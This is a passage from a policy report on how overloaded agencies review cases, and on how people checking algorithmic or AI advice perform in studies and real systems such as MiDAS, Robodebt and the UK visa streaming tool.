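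These decisions were clearly worse than usual, though most still passed when the agency reviewed a set of 2011 approvals separately. It sent back 32% of those by the 44 judges, compared with 17% for all judges. The evidence doesn't establish that working fast made the judges more generous, since a judge who believes most claimants are disabled will find it easier to work fast. The patent study avoided this problem because the office, not the examiner, decided how much time each application got.

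Social Security judges still disagree widely, even with lighter caseloads. By 2023 they closed an average of 301 cases each, but their approval rates ranged from 6% to 95%, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). Some of that range reflects local differences in jobs and medical care. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, tried to adjust for differences between claims and still found that a typical claim's chance of approval ranged from 37% to 82% depending on the judge, according to a summary in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

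The inspector general rightly concluded that an extreme rate does not mean a judge is wrong, because the agency's Appeals Council agreed with most of these judges more than 70% of the time. But the council mainly checks whether enough evidence supports a decision and whether the judge followed the law, so two judges could decide the same close case in opposite ways and both pass. Reducing the workload may be necessary for careful review, but it doesn't make reviewers agree on what counts as a disability.

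### Quality review for veterans' appeals

Agencies that can't give every case enough time might check some of the decisions and correct the mistakes. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals from veterans refused benefits by the Department of Veterans Affairs, tried this for years. Veterans who lose there can appeal to a specialist federal court. Around 90 judges decided about 50,000 cases a year, with more than 425,000 cases pending, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

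The board's computer randomly picked between 5% and 10% of draft decisions for a team of experienced attorneys to check. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

Random selection turned the programme into an experiment, although nobody had designed it as one. The reviewed cases should have been just as difficult as the others, so any later difference between the groups should have come from the review:

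effect of review = return rate of reviewed cases − return rate of other cases.

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent a decision back.

The sample was large enough to make this a strong result. Even at a 5% review rate, attorneys would have reviewed about 30,000 cases. If 10% of decisions led to an appeal, chance would rarely have produced a gap of more than about 0.35 percentage points between the groups, so a useful improvement would very likely have shown up.

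The comparison could have missed a benefit if judges learned from the attorneys' notes and wrote better decisions in every case, because both groups would have improved together. But it would be odd for the notes to improve a judge's other work without improving the drafts they were about.

Ames and colleagues concluded that the programme mainly served to reassure Congress and other overseers. The board told Congress that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered this figure, so the board had a reason to define errors narrowly. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of errors, the court returned nearly three-quarters of them.

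That last figure is weaker evidence than the experiment because veterans with strong objections are the most likely to appeal. If one in ten appealed and the court returned 75% of those cases, it would have found fault with 7.5% of all decisions. The board could still be 92.5% accurate if all its other decisions were right, but nobody knows whether they were. The court also returns many cases because the board explained its decision badly, and the veteran may still lose when the board decides again.

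David Ames, who had run the review office, said it was wasting some of the board's best attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors. The researchers based their proposals on a pilot he designed there for a different kind of review. They want to combine internal management, pressure from courts and oversight by the people affected by the decisions, because an agency that grades itself has too strong an incentive to grade itself well.

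The board's later record supports them. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) told Congress for the GAO that the attorneys still looked only for "undebatable" errors. Most of the team and its chief had to agree before they could send a judge a note, and the judge could ignore it. The court was returning about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, but the board had not fully analysed why. The board had also lost data, and auditors could not verify its accuracy rate for two of the four years they examined. The GAO says the board has since been developing monthly reports that tell judges which of their decisions the court returned.

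### Looking for errors that recur

For years, the Social Security Appeals Council returned badly reasoned decisions to judges one at a time, but the same mistakes kept recurring. It also published the results of small random samples, which changed little. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how the council then began using its reviews differently. Gerald Ray was one of the council's senior judges and built much of the new system, so this is an insider's account.

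The council first mapped the rules for disability claims as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. When staff reviewed a decision, they answered the relevant questions from a list of more than 500, and their answers recorded exactly where the judge had departed from the rules. Analysts could then look for patterns in these errors. The council could send a short training module to a judge who kept misapplying a rule. If nearly all judges misapplied it, the rule was probably unclear and needed rewriting.

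| Measure | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of its cases that the council returned to judges | 21.8% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Cases that courts returned, as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

Ray and Lubbers call the results impressive, but the figures are mixed. The council both trained the judges and decided which cases to return, and each of its employees handled 46% more appeals in 2013 than in 2011. It may have returned fewer cases partly because it looked at them less closely. The courts' figures are a more independent check, and most of their improvement disappeared in 2014. They are a crude measure, though, because a court often returns a case in a later year than the claimant filed it.

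The number of very fast, very generous judges fell from 32 in 2009 to seven in 2013. Feedback may have helped, but some judges also left, and the agency disciplined or retrained others. The agency also capped new assignments at 1,200 cases a year in 2012 and 960 in 2013. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to say how much each change contributed.

The council's method is still more promising than the veterans' board's, because it gives reviewers a reason to look for errors instead of a reason to overlook them. In *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), Ray joined Ho and Marcus, two of the researchers who studied the veterans' board, in calling for systematic quality assurance. But the council's method needs thousands of similar cases and detailed rules, so a body whose most important cases are rare and unlike each other would have much less to learn from.

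### Why overload means approval in some agencies and refusal in others

Lack of time led patent examiners to approve more and immigration authorities to refuse more. The usual explanations for such a difference are incentives, rights of appeal and which mistakes other people notice, and each explains part of the record.

The patent office has a financial incentive to grant patents. Its examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination, and it makes up much of the gap with fees it collects only on patents it grants, as Wasserman told the Senate. But this incentive can't explain why the same examiner grants more patents after a promotion, because the office's fees don't change when an examiner moves up a grade.

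In most of these agencies, the right to appeal also gives officials a reason to approve. Refused inventors and disability claimants can challenge the decision, as the developer of an AI model can, and an official can avoid that trouble by approving. Immigrants can appeal too, but overload still worked against them. The explanation may therefore hold only for people who are able to use their right to appeal, which many immigrants are not.

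The amount of work that each outcome requires fits better.

| Reviewer | Outcome that takes less work | What went with less time per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patent examiners | Grant, because a refusal needs reasons | More grants |
| Board of Immigration Appeals | Uphold the judge, with no opinion | More refusals |
| Social Security judges | Approve, sometimes without a hearing | Near-uniform approval by some judges |

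The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner must grant it unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse. A Social Security judge must discuss the evidence and give reasons when refusing a claim, but can approve a strong one from the written record alone. By the time a case reached the immigration board, a judge had usually ordered deportation, and a board member could uphold that order with a standard form. The law clerks fit this pattern too, because an immigrant generally has to prove a right to asylum, and a judge without a clerk has less time to find the evidence for it.

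This explanation is drawn from only three cases, and it will naturally fit the cases it came from. The Social Security evidence is also only partly consistent with it. In 2023, the judges who refused the most claims generally decided fewer cases than their colleagues, as one would expect if refusals take longer, but the judges who approved the most did not decide unusually many. Evidence from the veterans' board can't show whether the explanation is right, because only veterans can take the board's decisions to court, so the court sees wrongful refusals and never wrongful approvals.

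Overseers can discourage adjudicators from defaulting to the easier decision by checking those decisions for mistakes. Social Security must check half of state examiners' approvals before paying them, according to Warshawsky and Marchand, and in 2011 it began sampling judges' approvals too. Judges' average approval rate fell from 67% in 2010 to 57% in 2023, though changes in the economy and in who applied may account for some of the drop. Such checks can also overcorrect, because a judge who knows that reviewers check mainly approvals can avoid review by denying claims.

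The designers of a review can decide in advance what happens to cases that nobody has time to examine. If a release or a refusal to disclose goes ahead unless an official writes a reasoned objection, more cases will probably lead to fewer objections, even if the cases are no safer.

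## Controlled experiments on reviewers, inspectors and machine advice

Researchers can rarely isolate a single cause from the records of overloaded agencies, because rules, staff and caseloads tend to change together. In an experiment, they can change one thing at random and measure the effect. But many participants are students, the tasks are usually simpler than real casework, and people may behave differently when they know someone is watching.

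### Officials with an AI assistant

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) ran a careful trial using files from the Los Angeles court that is now introducing an AI tool for debt cases. They trained 66 law students to review the files and gave each student 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. The students decided whether each file met seven legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. For a randomly chosen group, an AI assistant recommended an answer to each question and quoted the supporting lines from the file.

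Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students without it, and spent 26% less time on each. That saving would let the same staff handle about 35% more cases. But the assistant made little difference in catching the most serious defects, those that should have stopped the creditor from winning at all. Unaided students caught eight of 11, and students with the assistant caught nine.

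The difference between the students and the court was larger. The court had refused none of a random sample of 92 requests, although the researchers found six with a defect of that kind. Its lawyers spend an average of four minutes on a case, while the students had up to ten minutes and a checklist, and probably expected to find errors. The numbers are very small, but a checklist and a few more minutes might do more to catch serious defects than the AI did.

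The largest trial involved 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, gave one group JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and trained them to use it. A second group got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology, and a third got only the general course. Districts where more judges had both JudgeGPT and the training to use it resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 6.3%, and slightly fewer decisions led to an appeal.

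The trial studied real judges with real dockets, which is rare in this research. But they used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, not to get a recommended verdict, so the trial gives little evidence on whether judges would notice a wrong recommendation.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested that directly in *LLMs in social services* (2026). They gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions to 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food stamps. Thirty-one caseworkers answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

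Without a chatbot, caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly. They got 76% right with the most accurate chatbots and 57% with the least accurate. But a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds on easy questions, which they could mostly answer without help. On the hardest questions, even caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, so they were rejecting good advice when they needed it. In real work they could have looked up the rules, which would probably have prevented some of these mistakes.

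### When a machine clears a dangerous case

Security analysts who sort suspicious emails have a problem closer to that of a body sorting software flaws, because most of what they receive doesn't need action. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional analysts and asked each to sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Some analysts could see the verdicts of Microsoft's AI agent. Bono, who works for Microsoft, had found no mistakes in those verdicts, so he planted some by switching a few.

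| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who called it harmless, with the agent | Analysts who called it harmless, without the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 46% | 52% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted mistake) | 46% | 17% |

A "malicious" verdict from the agent made no statistically significant difference to the analysts' answers, so they were not simply approving what it flagged. A "harmless" verdict made a large difference, reducing false alarms but also making analysts almost three times as likely to miss a malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared.

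Bono concludes that analysts gain little from looking at emails the agent has cleared, and Microsoft's product already closes those automatically. Skipping them saves far more time than reading files with an assistant does. Analysts found 3 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, depending on the agent's accuracy and how common such emails were, and about four fifths of the gain came from skipping the cleared emails.

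For phishing, that may be a good trade. But analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught 54% of those emails, while a system that closes them automatically catches none. If the agent wrongly cleared 20 malicious emails, people rechecking them at the rates in the experiment would find about 11 if they could see the verdict and about 17 if they couldn't. Analysts without the agent also wrongly flagged more of the harmless emails, 35% compared with 14% for those who saw its verdict. Auditors should therefore recheck cleared cases without seeing the machine's verdict, at least when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

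This looks like automation bias, which an earlier set of experiments in the Netherlands did not find. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three studies with between 605 and 1,345 participants. In the first, people read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told that it came from a human expert.

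The results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to a machine than to an expert, while Bono compared a machine's advice with no advice at all. People may follow bad advice too readily whether it comes from a person or a machine.

In their second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third study, with civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits cases, and the researchers suspect that this had made officials unusually alert. Officials elsewhere may be less alert. *‘Just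 like I thought’* (2023) found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations if these confirm their own professional judgment, which makes them least likely to accept a correction when that judgment is wrong.

Many governments nevertheless rely on a human check to make algorithms safe. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that these policies can make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He wants agencies to show evidence that the human check works before they adopt an algorithm. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, still described human review as the default safeguard in American policy.

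Part of the appeal of human review may be that it makes decisions look fair. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. People consider a machine's rulings less fair than a human judge's, and the researchers tested whether having a human review the algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision would reduce this gap. It removed the gap in at least some of these settings. Human review could therefore win public trust whether or not the reviewer catches any mistakes.

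Green's conclusion seems right for many current policies but too pessimistic about human review in general. The Los Angeles students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and with its help they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though that difference could be due to chance. They could check a quoted line in seconds. Human review is much less promising when checking an answer takes as long as working it out, as it may when a machine predicts how much harm a software flaw could do. People are also especially likely to skip checking automated advice when they are busy with other tasks, according to older research on aviation, medicine and the military summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

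### Why people miss rare dangers

People also miss a larger share of dangerous cases when those cases are rare, even without a machine's advice. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search for targets on a screen. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and they study it because targets are also rare in some important real searches. For example, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

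Two measures help to explain what goes wrong. Let *H* be the share of dangerous cases that a reviewer catches, *F* the share of harmless ones that she wrongly flags, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on the bell curve. Then

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

measures how well she tells the two kinds apart, and

criterion = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

measures how reluctant she is to raise an alarm.

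*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other items, hardly changed. The shift was not reliably smaller among professional radiologists and airport screeners than among novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average is probably somewhat lower.

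The "harmless" verdicts in Bono's trial had much the same result. For emails the agent had cleared, analysts working without the agent had a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a criterion of −0.3, while analysts who saw its verdict had a sensitivity of 1.2 and a criterion of 0.5. The verdict made analysts more reluctant to raise an alarm but no better at telling malicious emails from harmless ones.

Some reluctance is sensible. If a share *p* of cases is dangerous, a reviewer who wants to minimise total harm should raise an alarm only when what she sees is more than

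(1 − *p*) / *p* × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss)

times as likely in a dangerous case as in a harmless one. If both errors do equal harm, this threshold is 1 when half the cases are dangerous and 99 when one in a hundred is. But if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for the rare danger falls back to 1. Reviewers who become much less suspicious simply because danger is rare are therefore making a mistake if the rare cases are catastrophic. Bono had told his analysts that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right and gave them four times as many points for catching a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one. Their threshold for cleared emails should have been about 4.75, so they had good reason to trust those verdicts to some extent.

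Boredom also seems to contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls more than 1,400 times. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. If that holds outside the laboratory, shorter shifts and more varied work might help.

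Many obvious remedies have failed. Making people wait before answering didn't remove the effect, nor did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, and only one helped people find more rare targets: short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

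Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the known targets through the ordinary work instead. Fifty students did 250 real searches, 25 of which contained a target, mixed with 50 planted searches that all contained one. They found more of the real targets than without the planted searches, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A single burst of 50 extra searches, half of them with a target, worked about as well for 52 other students. But in a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Airports in many countries already insert images of fake weapons into scans of passengers' bags, mainly for training and monitoring. Planting targets may not beat simpler methods, though, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection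 over having two people read each scan.

A review body could plant files with known serious flaws in the same way. The planted files would also measure how many dangerous cases reviewers miss, which a small random audit can't do when those cases are rare. But the files have to resemble the dangers reviewers should be looking for, and the worst case may be unlike anything seen before.

Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When danger is rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that a harmless case was harmless, so people learn to expect no danger. Feedback that concentrates on misses has the opposite effect.

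In experiments without feedback, people sorting items into vague categories instead widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who rarely sees a severe flaw might then start calling moderate ones severe. Caruso and colleagues note that this shift has not appeared reliably in visual search. Reading bug reports involves both searching and categorising, so it's hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

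Triage should reduce the prevalence effect among the cases it flags. In the hypothetical agency with 10,000 cases, sorting raised the share of dangerous cases from 1% to 16% in the pile that people read, but lowered it to about 0.05% in the cleared pile. Auditors of the cleared pile would be looking for something even rarer than cancer in a screening clinic, so planted cases would be most useful there.

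### Inspectors who compare their judgments

Reviewers may also reach different decisions on the same facts. In 2014, Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the food safety programme in King County, Washington, began a trial that measured how often this happened among restaurant inspectors and tried to reduce it. They randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored violations on separate forms and then discussed their differences. The department used the results to find the rules that caused the most confusion and trained the inspectors on them.

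Inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations inspectors recorded by 17–19%, and the differences between inspectors seemed to shrink.

Finding more violations doesn't prove greater accuracy, because the inspectors may have become stricter and nobody knew the true number. But the King County result is better evidence for internal checking than the result from the veterans' board, where attorneys' notes to judges had no measurable effect. In King County, both colleagues had seen the kitchen, neither was grading the other for Congress, and discussing a difference could change how they inspected later restaurants. If two people do one inspection together on one day in five, the method uses about a tenth of their capacity while it lasts.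 An equities review could try this by having two officials assess the same flaw separately and then compare answers. This would also show how often the decision depends on who makes it.

### What to inspect, and who pays the auditor

Two field experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how a regulator should direct its scrutiny of polluting factories. In the first, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a set of plants chosen at random rather than by officials.

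Duflo and colleagues found that the programme did well on the usual measures of activity but reduced pollution only slightly. Inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit plants in the programme and to cite them for violations, but they were no more likely to find extreme polluters.

The explanation is that officials had already been targeting the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants could get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. The regulator also reserved costly penalties mostly for extreme polluters. Officials had therefore already visited many of the plants where an inspection could lead to a serious penalty, and the extra random inspections mostly went to plants that were unlikely to face one. Using a model based on the experiment, the researchers estimated that an inspection chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much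 as a random one. Even so, officials had poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

The second trial concerned private auditors in Gujarat, where certain plants had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. The true figure was 59%, according to a summary of *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Auditors who reported honestly risked losing the client, so many recorded a reading just below the limit.

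The researchers changed those incentives for 233 of the 473 plants in the trial. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could no longer reward a favourable report. Other agencies re-measured pollution at randomly chosen plants to check the auditors' work. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned a bonus. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their emissions.

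The trial can't show how much each of these changes contributed, because they were mostly introduced together. But it is unusually strong evidence, since it ran for two years with working auditors and measured pollution as well as paperwork. The same conflict of interest could affect outside auditors whom AI companies choose and pay.

Random selection worked badly in the first trial, where it determined which plants inspectors visited and so made no use of what officials knew. It worked well in the second, where it determined who audited each plant and which auditors had their work checked. This prevented plants from choosing lenient auditors and auditors from knowing which false reports would go unchecked. A review body can let experts choose most of the cases for close attention and assign reviewers and checks at random.

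It should also choose some cases at random, because officials who look only where they expect trouble can't discover what they are missing. If targeted inspections achieve three times as much as random ones, switching a tenth of them to random selection would lose about 7% of the benefit, and probably less, since officials would give up their least promising targets first. The loss could be even smaller for AI-found software flaws, because reviewers have less information for choosing targets. Gujarat's officials dealt with the same factories year after year, whereas a newly discovered flaw has no record and machine-made severity ratings are of little help.

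## Government systems that sort cases by algorithm

Several governments already use software to decide which cases officials examine closely. Nobody assigned cases to these systems at random, so the evidence is harder to interpret than an experiment's. But the systems have handled millions of real cases over several years, long enough for their past decisions to become part of the data they use.

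### Finding the disability claims most likely to succeed

The US Social Security Administration's Quick Disability Determination process has used a predictive model nationwide since 2008 to pick out disability claims that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence should be quick to obtain. A flagged claim goes within one working day to an examiner experienced in priority cases, who applies the usual standards and can still deny the claim.

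*Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022) reports that the model flagged between 6.3% and 7.4% of claims a year from 2015 to 2020. Examiners decided the flagged claims in a median of 13 or 14 days, compared with 83 to 100 days for other claims.

The model clearly flags very ill people. Koudou and Dely report that among adults who applied in 2015 and eventually received benefits, 32.1% of those with flagged claims died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others. They don't report what share of flagged claims examiners granted, which is the obvious test of such a model.

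The model probably misses many serious cases too. It flagged about 125,000 adult claims in 2015 and left about 2.1 million unflagged. If a third of the unflagged claims eventually succeeded, roughly 31,000 of those claimants died within a year, compared with at most 40,000 of the flagged claimants. Some of the deaths among unflagged claimants were surely unforeseeable, but a model that flags only near-certain approvals will miss serious cases with thinner records.

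Such a miss does limited harm because the claimant joins the ordinary queue, where she would have been without the model, and an examiner still decides her claim. She may wait about ten weeks longer than necessary, which matters a great deal if she is dying, but she can still be approved. By contrast, an entry outside the National Vulnerability Database's priority classes may never reach an analyst.

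The process mainly shortens claimants' waits and saves examiners little work. Even if the flagged 7% of claims needed no work, the same staff could handle only about 8% more cases.

### Visa applications rated red, amber or green

From 2015 the British Home Office, which was handling about 2.9 million visa applications a year, used a "streaming tool" to sort them by risk. The tool began as a series of yes-or-no questions. A later version added up points for nationality, travel history, age and other factors, including records of how similar applicants had broken immigration rules. It then rated each application green, amber or red, and an official decided whether to grant the visa.

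David Bolt, then the independent inspector of the immigration system, examined the tool twice. Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, gave these figures for visitor visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017:

| Rating | Decisions expected per official per day | Applications | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 3.6% |
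| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 51.4% |

In a working day of seven and a half hours, those targets allow six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one.

A good sorting tool would produce different refusal rates even if officials never saw the colours, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the colours swayed anyone. Bolt worried that they did, because officials might look for evidence that confirmed the rating. The checking system made this more likely. Managers had to review decisions that went against the rating, such as refusing a green application or granting a red one, but not those that followed it, so a mistake made by both the tool and the official was likely to go unnoticed. In two months, Croydon's officials made more than 3,600 visitor decisions that went against the rating, which the office's five managers had to check.

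However, officials did not simply follow the ratings. They granted nearly half of the red visitor applications. Among applications to settle in Britain, Croydon granted 72% of those rated red and only 62.5% of those rated amber, the reverse of what the ratings implied. In his second report, *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, Bolt (2020) was confident that officials did not automatically refuse red applications. He was less sure that they considered each green application on its merits rather than approving it automatically, since Croydon granted about 99.5% of them.

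The worst flaw was in the data. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities and automatically gave applicants of those nationalities a red rating. A nationality could be listed for a high number of "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as offences such as overstaying.

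Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two equally trustworthy countries. Only one country is on the list, and applicants from the other are all rated green. If the colour alone caused the difference in refusals, officials refusing at Croydon's rates would turn down 514 applicants from the listed country and 36 from the other. The next update would count those refusals as adverse events, and the listed country would stay on the list. In reality, the colour probably caused only part of the gap. The Home Office could have measured that part by hiding the colour from officials for a random sample of applications.

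Applicants had little chance of correcting a mistake themselves. Visitors could not ask for an administrative review, in which another official looks for errors in a refusal. For applicants who could, mostly students, officials overturned 27% of the refusals they reviewed in 2017–18. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, and one large office was struggling that year, so the rate might have been lower for visitors if they had been allowed reviews.

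The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool in court as discriminatory and irrational. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but withdrew it in August 2020, before the court ruled.

The replacement sorted applications by complexity instead of risk. Staff checked four criteria, including whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of the applicant's yearly income and whether the planned stay was under a month. Applications that met at least three of the criteria went to junior officials, and the rest went to more senior ones. In October 2021, the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023). Neal, who had succeeded Bolt as inspector, found that officials were generally deciding applications on their merits but that there was too little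 routine checking of whether the sorting worked.

### Fraud findings without an investigator

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find people guilty of fraud with no employee deciding the case. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Pasquale, in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), cites a report that the state billed people for about five times their original benefits. The state acknowledges in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) that it collected some of the money by seizing wages and tax refunds.

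Many findings rested on a crude calculation. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job, and truthfully claim benefits for the other eight. The calculation would assign her $500 in wages for every week, so she would appear to have hidden income while claiming to be out of work.

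The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The computer had made 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those (MIRS News Service, 2017). The more widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from the first part of this review, in which 20,965 of 22,427 findings proved not to be fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017).

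A reversal did not always mean the claimant had been honest. The agency reversed findings that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. But the agency had accused these claimants of fraud without evidence of what they had earned in the weeks they claimed benefits for.

Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given many of the accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. The lack of appeals was therefore no sign that these findings were right. When people did appeal, only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld. An agency that monitored its appeals would have had good reason to stop the system early.

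Fraud findings were still often wrong when staff were involved. Employees had played some part in a second batch of about 28,000 cases, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 it reviewed, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. The error rate was much lower than for the computer alone, although the cases may have differed. But an employee who accepted the averaged wages was likely to make the same mistake as the computer.

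The agency returned these decisions to trained staff in August 2015 and later refunded about $20.8 million. More than 3,000 people also shared a $20 million settlement, which a judge finalised after almost nine years of litigation, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Robodebt

Australia made nearly the same mistake with welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2015 the government compared the yearly incomes in tax office records with the incomes people had reported every two weeks while on benefits. If someone could not explain a difference, the system could spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and use those averages to calculate a debt.

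Before the scheme, staff investigated such differences and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes payslips from years earlier. Shifting this work to recipients allowed the government to go from about 20,000 checks a year to about 20,000 a week.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of it. There is no single error rate comparable to Michigan's. Some recipients may well have owed money, but averaging could not establish how much.

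A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not comply with existing law, but the cabinet proposal omitted the need for new legislation. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The department neither appealed the rulings nor changed the system. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so one person could have a debt cancelled without others learning that their debts were also unlawful.

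Appeals therefore corrected individual cases but not the rule that caused the errors. The government kept relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

### Child-welfare staff who overrode bad scores

Staff at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them scores from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children, based on records of welfare, criminal justice and health services. When the estimated risk was above a certain level, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

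A technical fault then created an accidental experiment by making some database queries wrongly return zeros, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Most were close to the correct value, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and decided. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

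Staff did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but the mix of reports they chose changed. Among reports that a correctly working model would place in the highest-risk group, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

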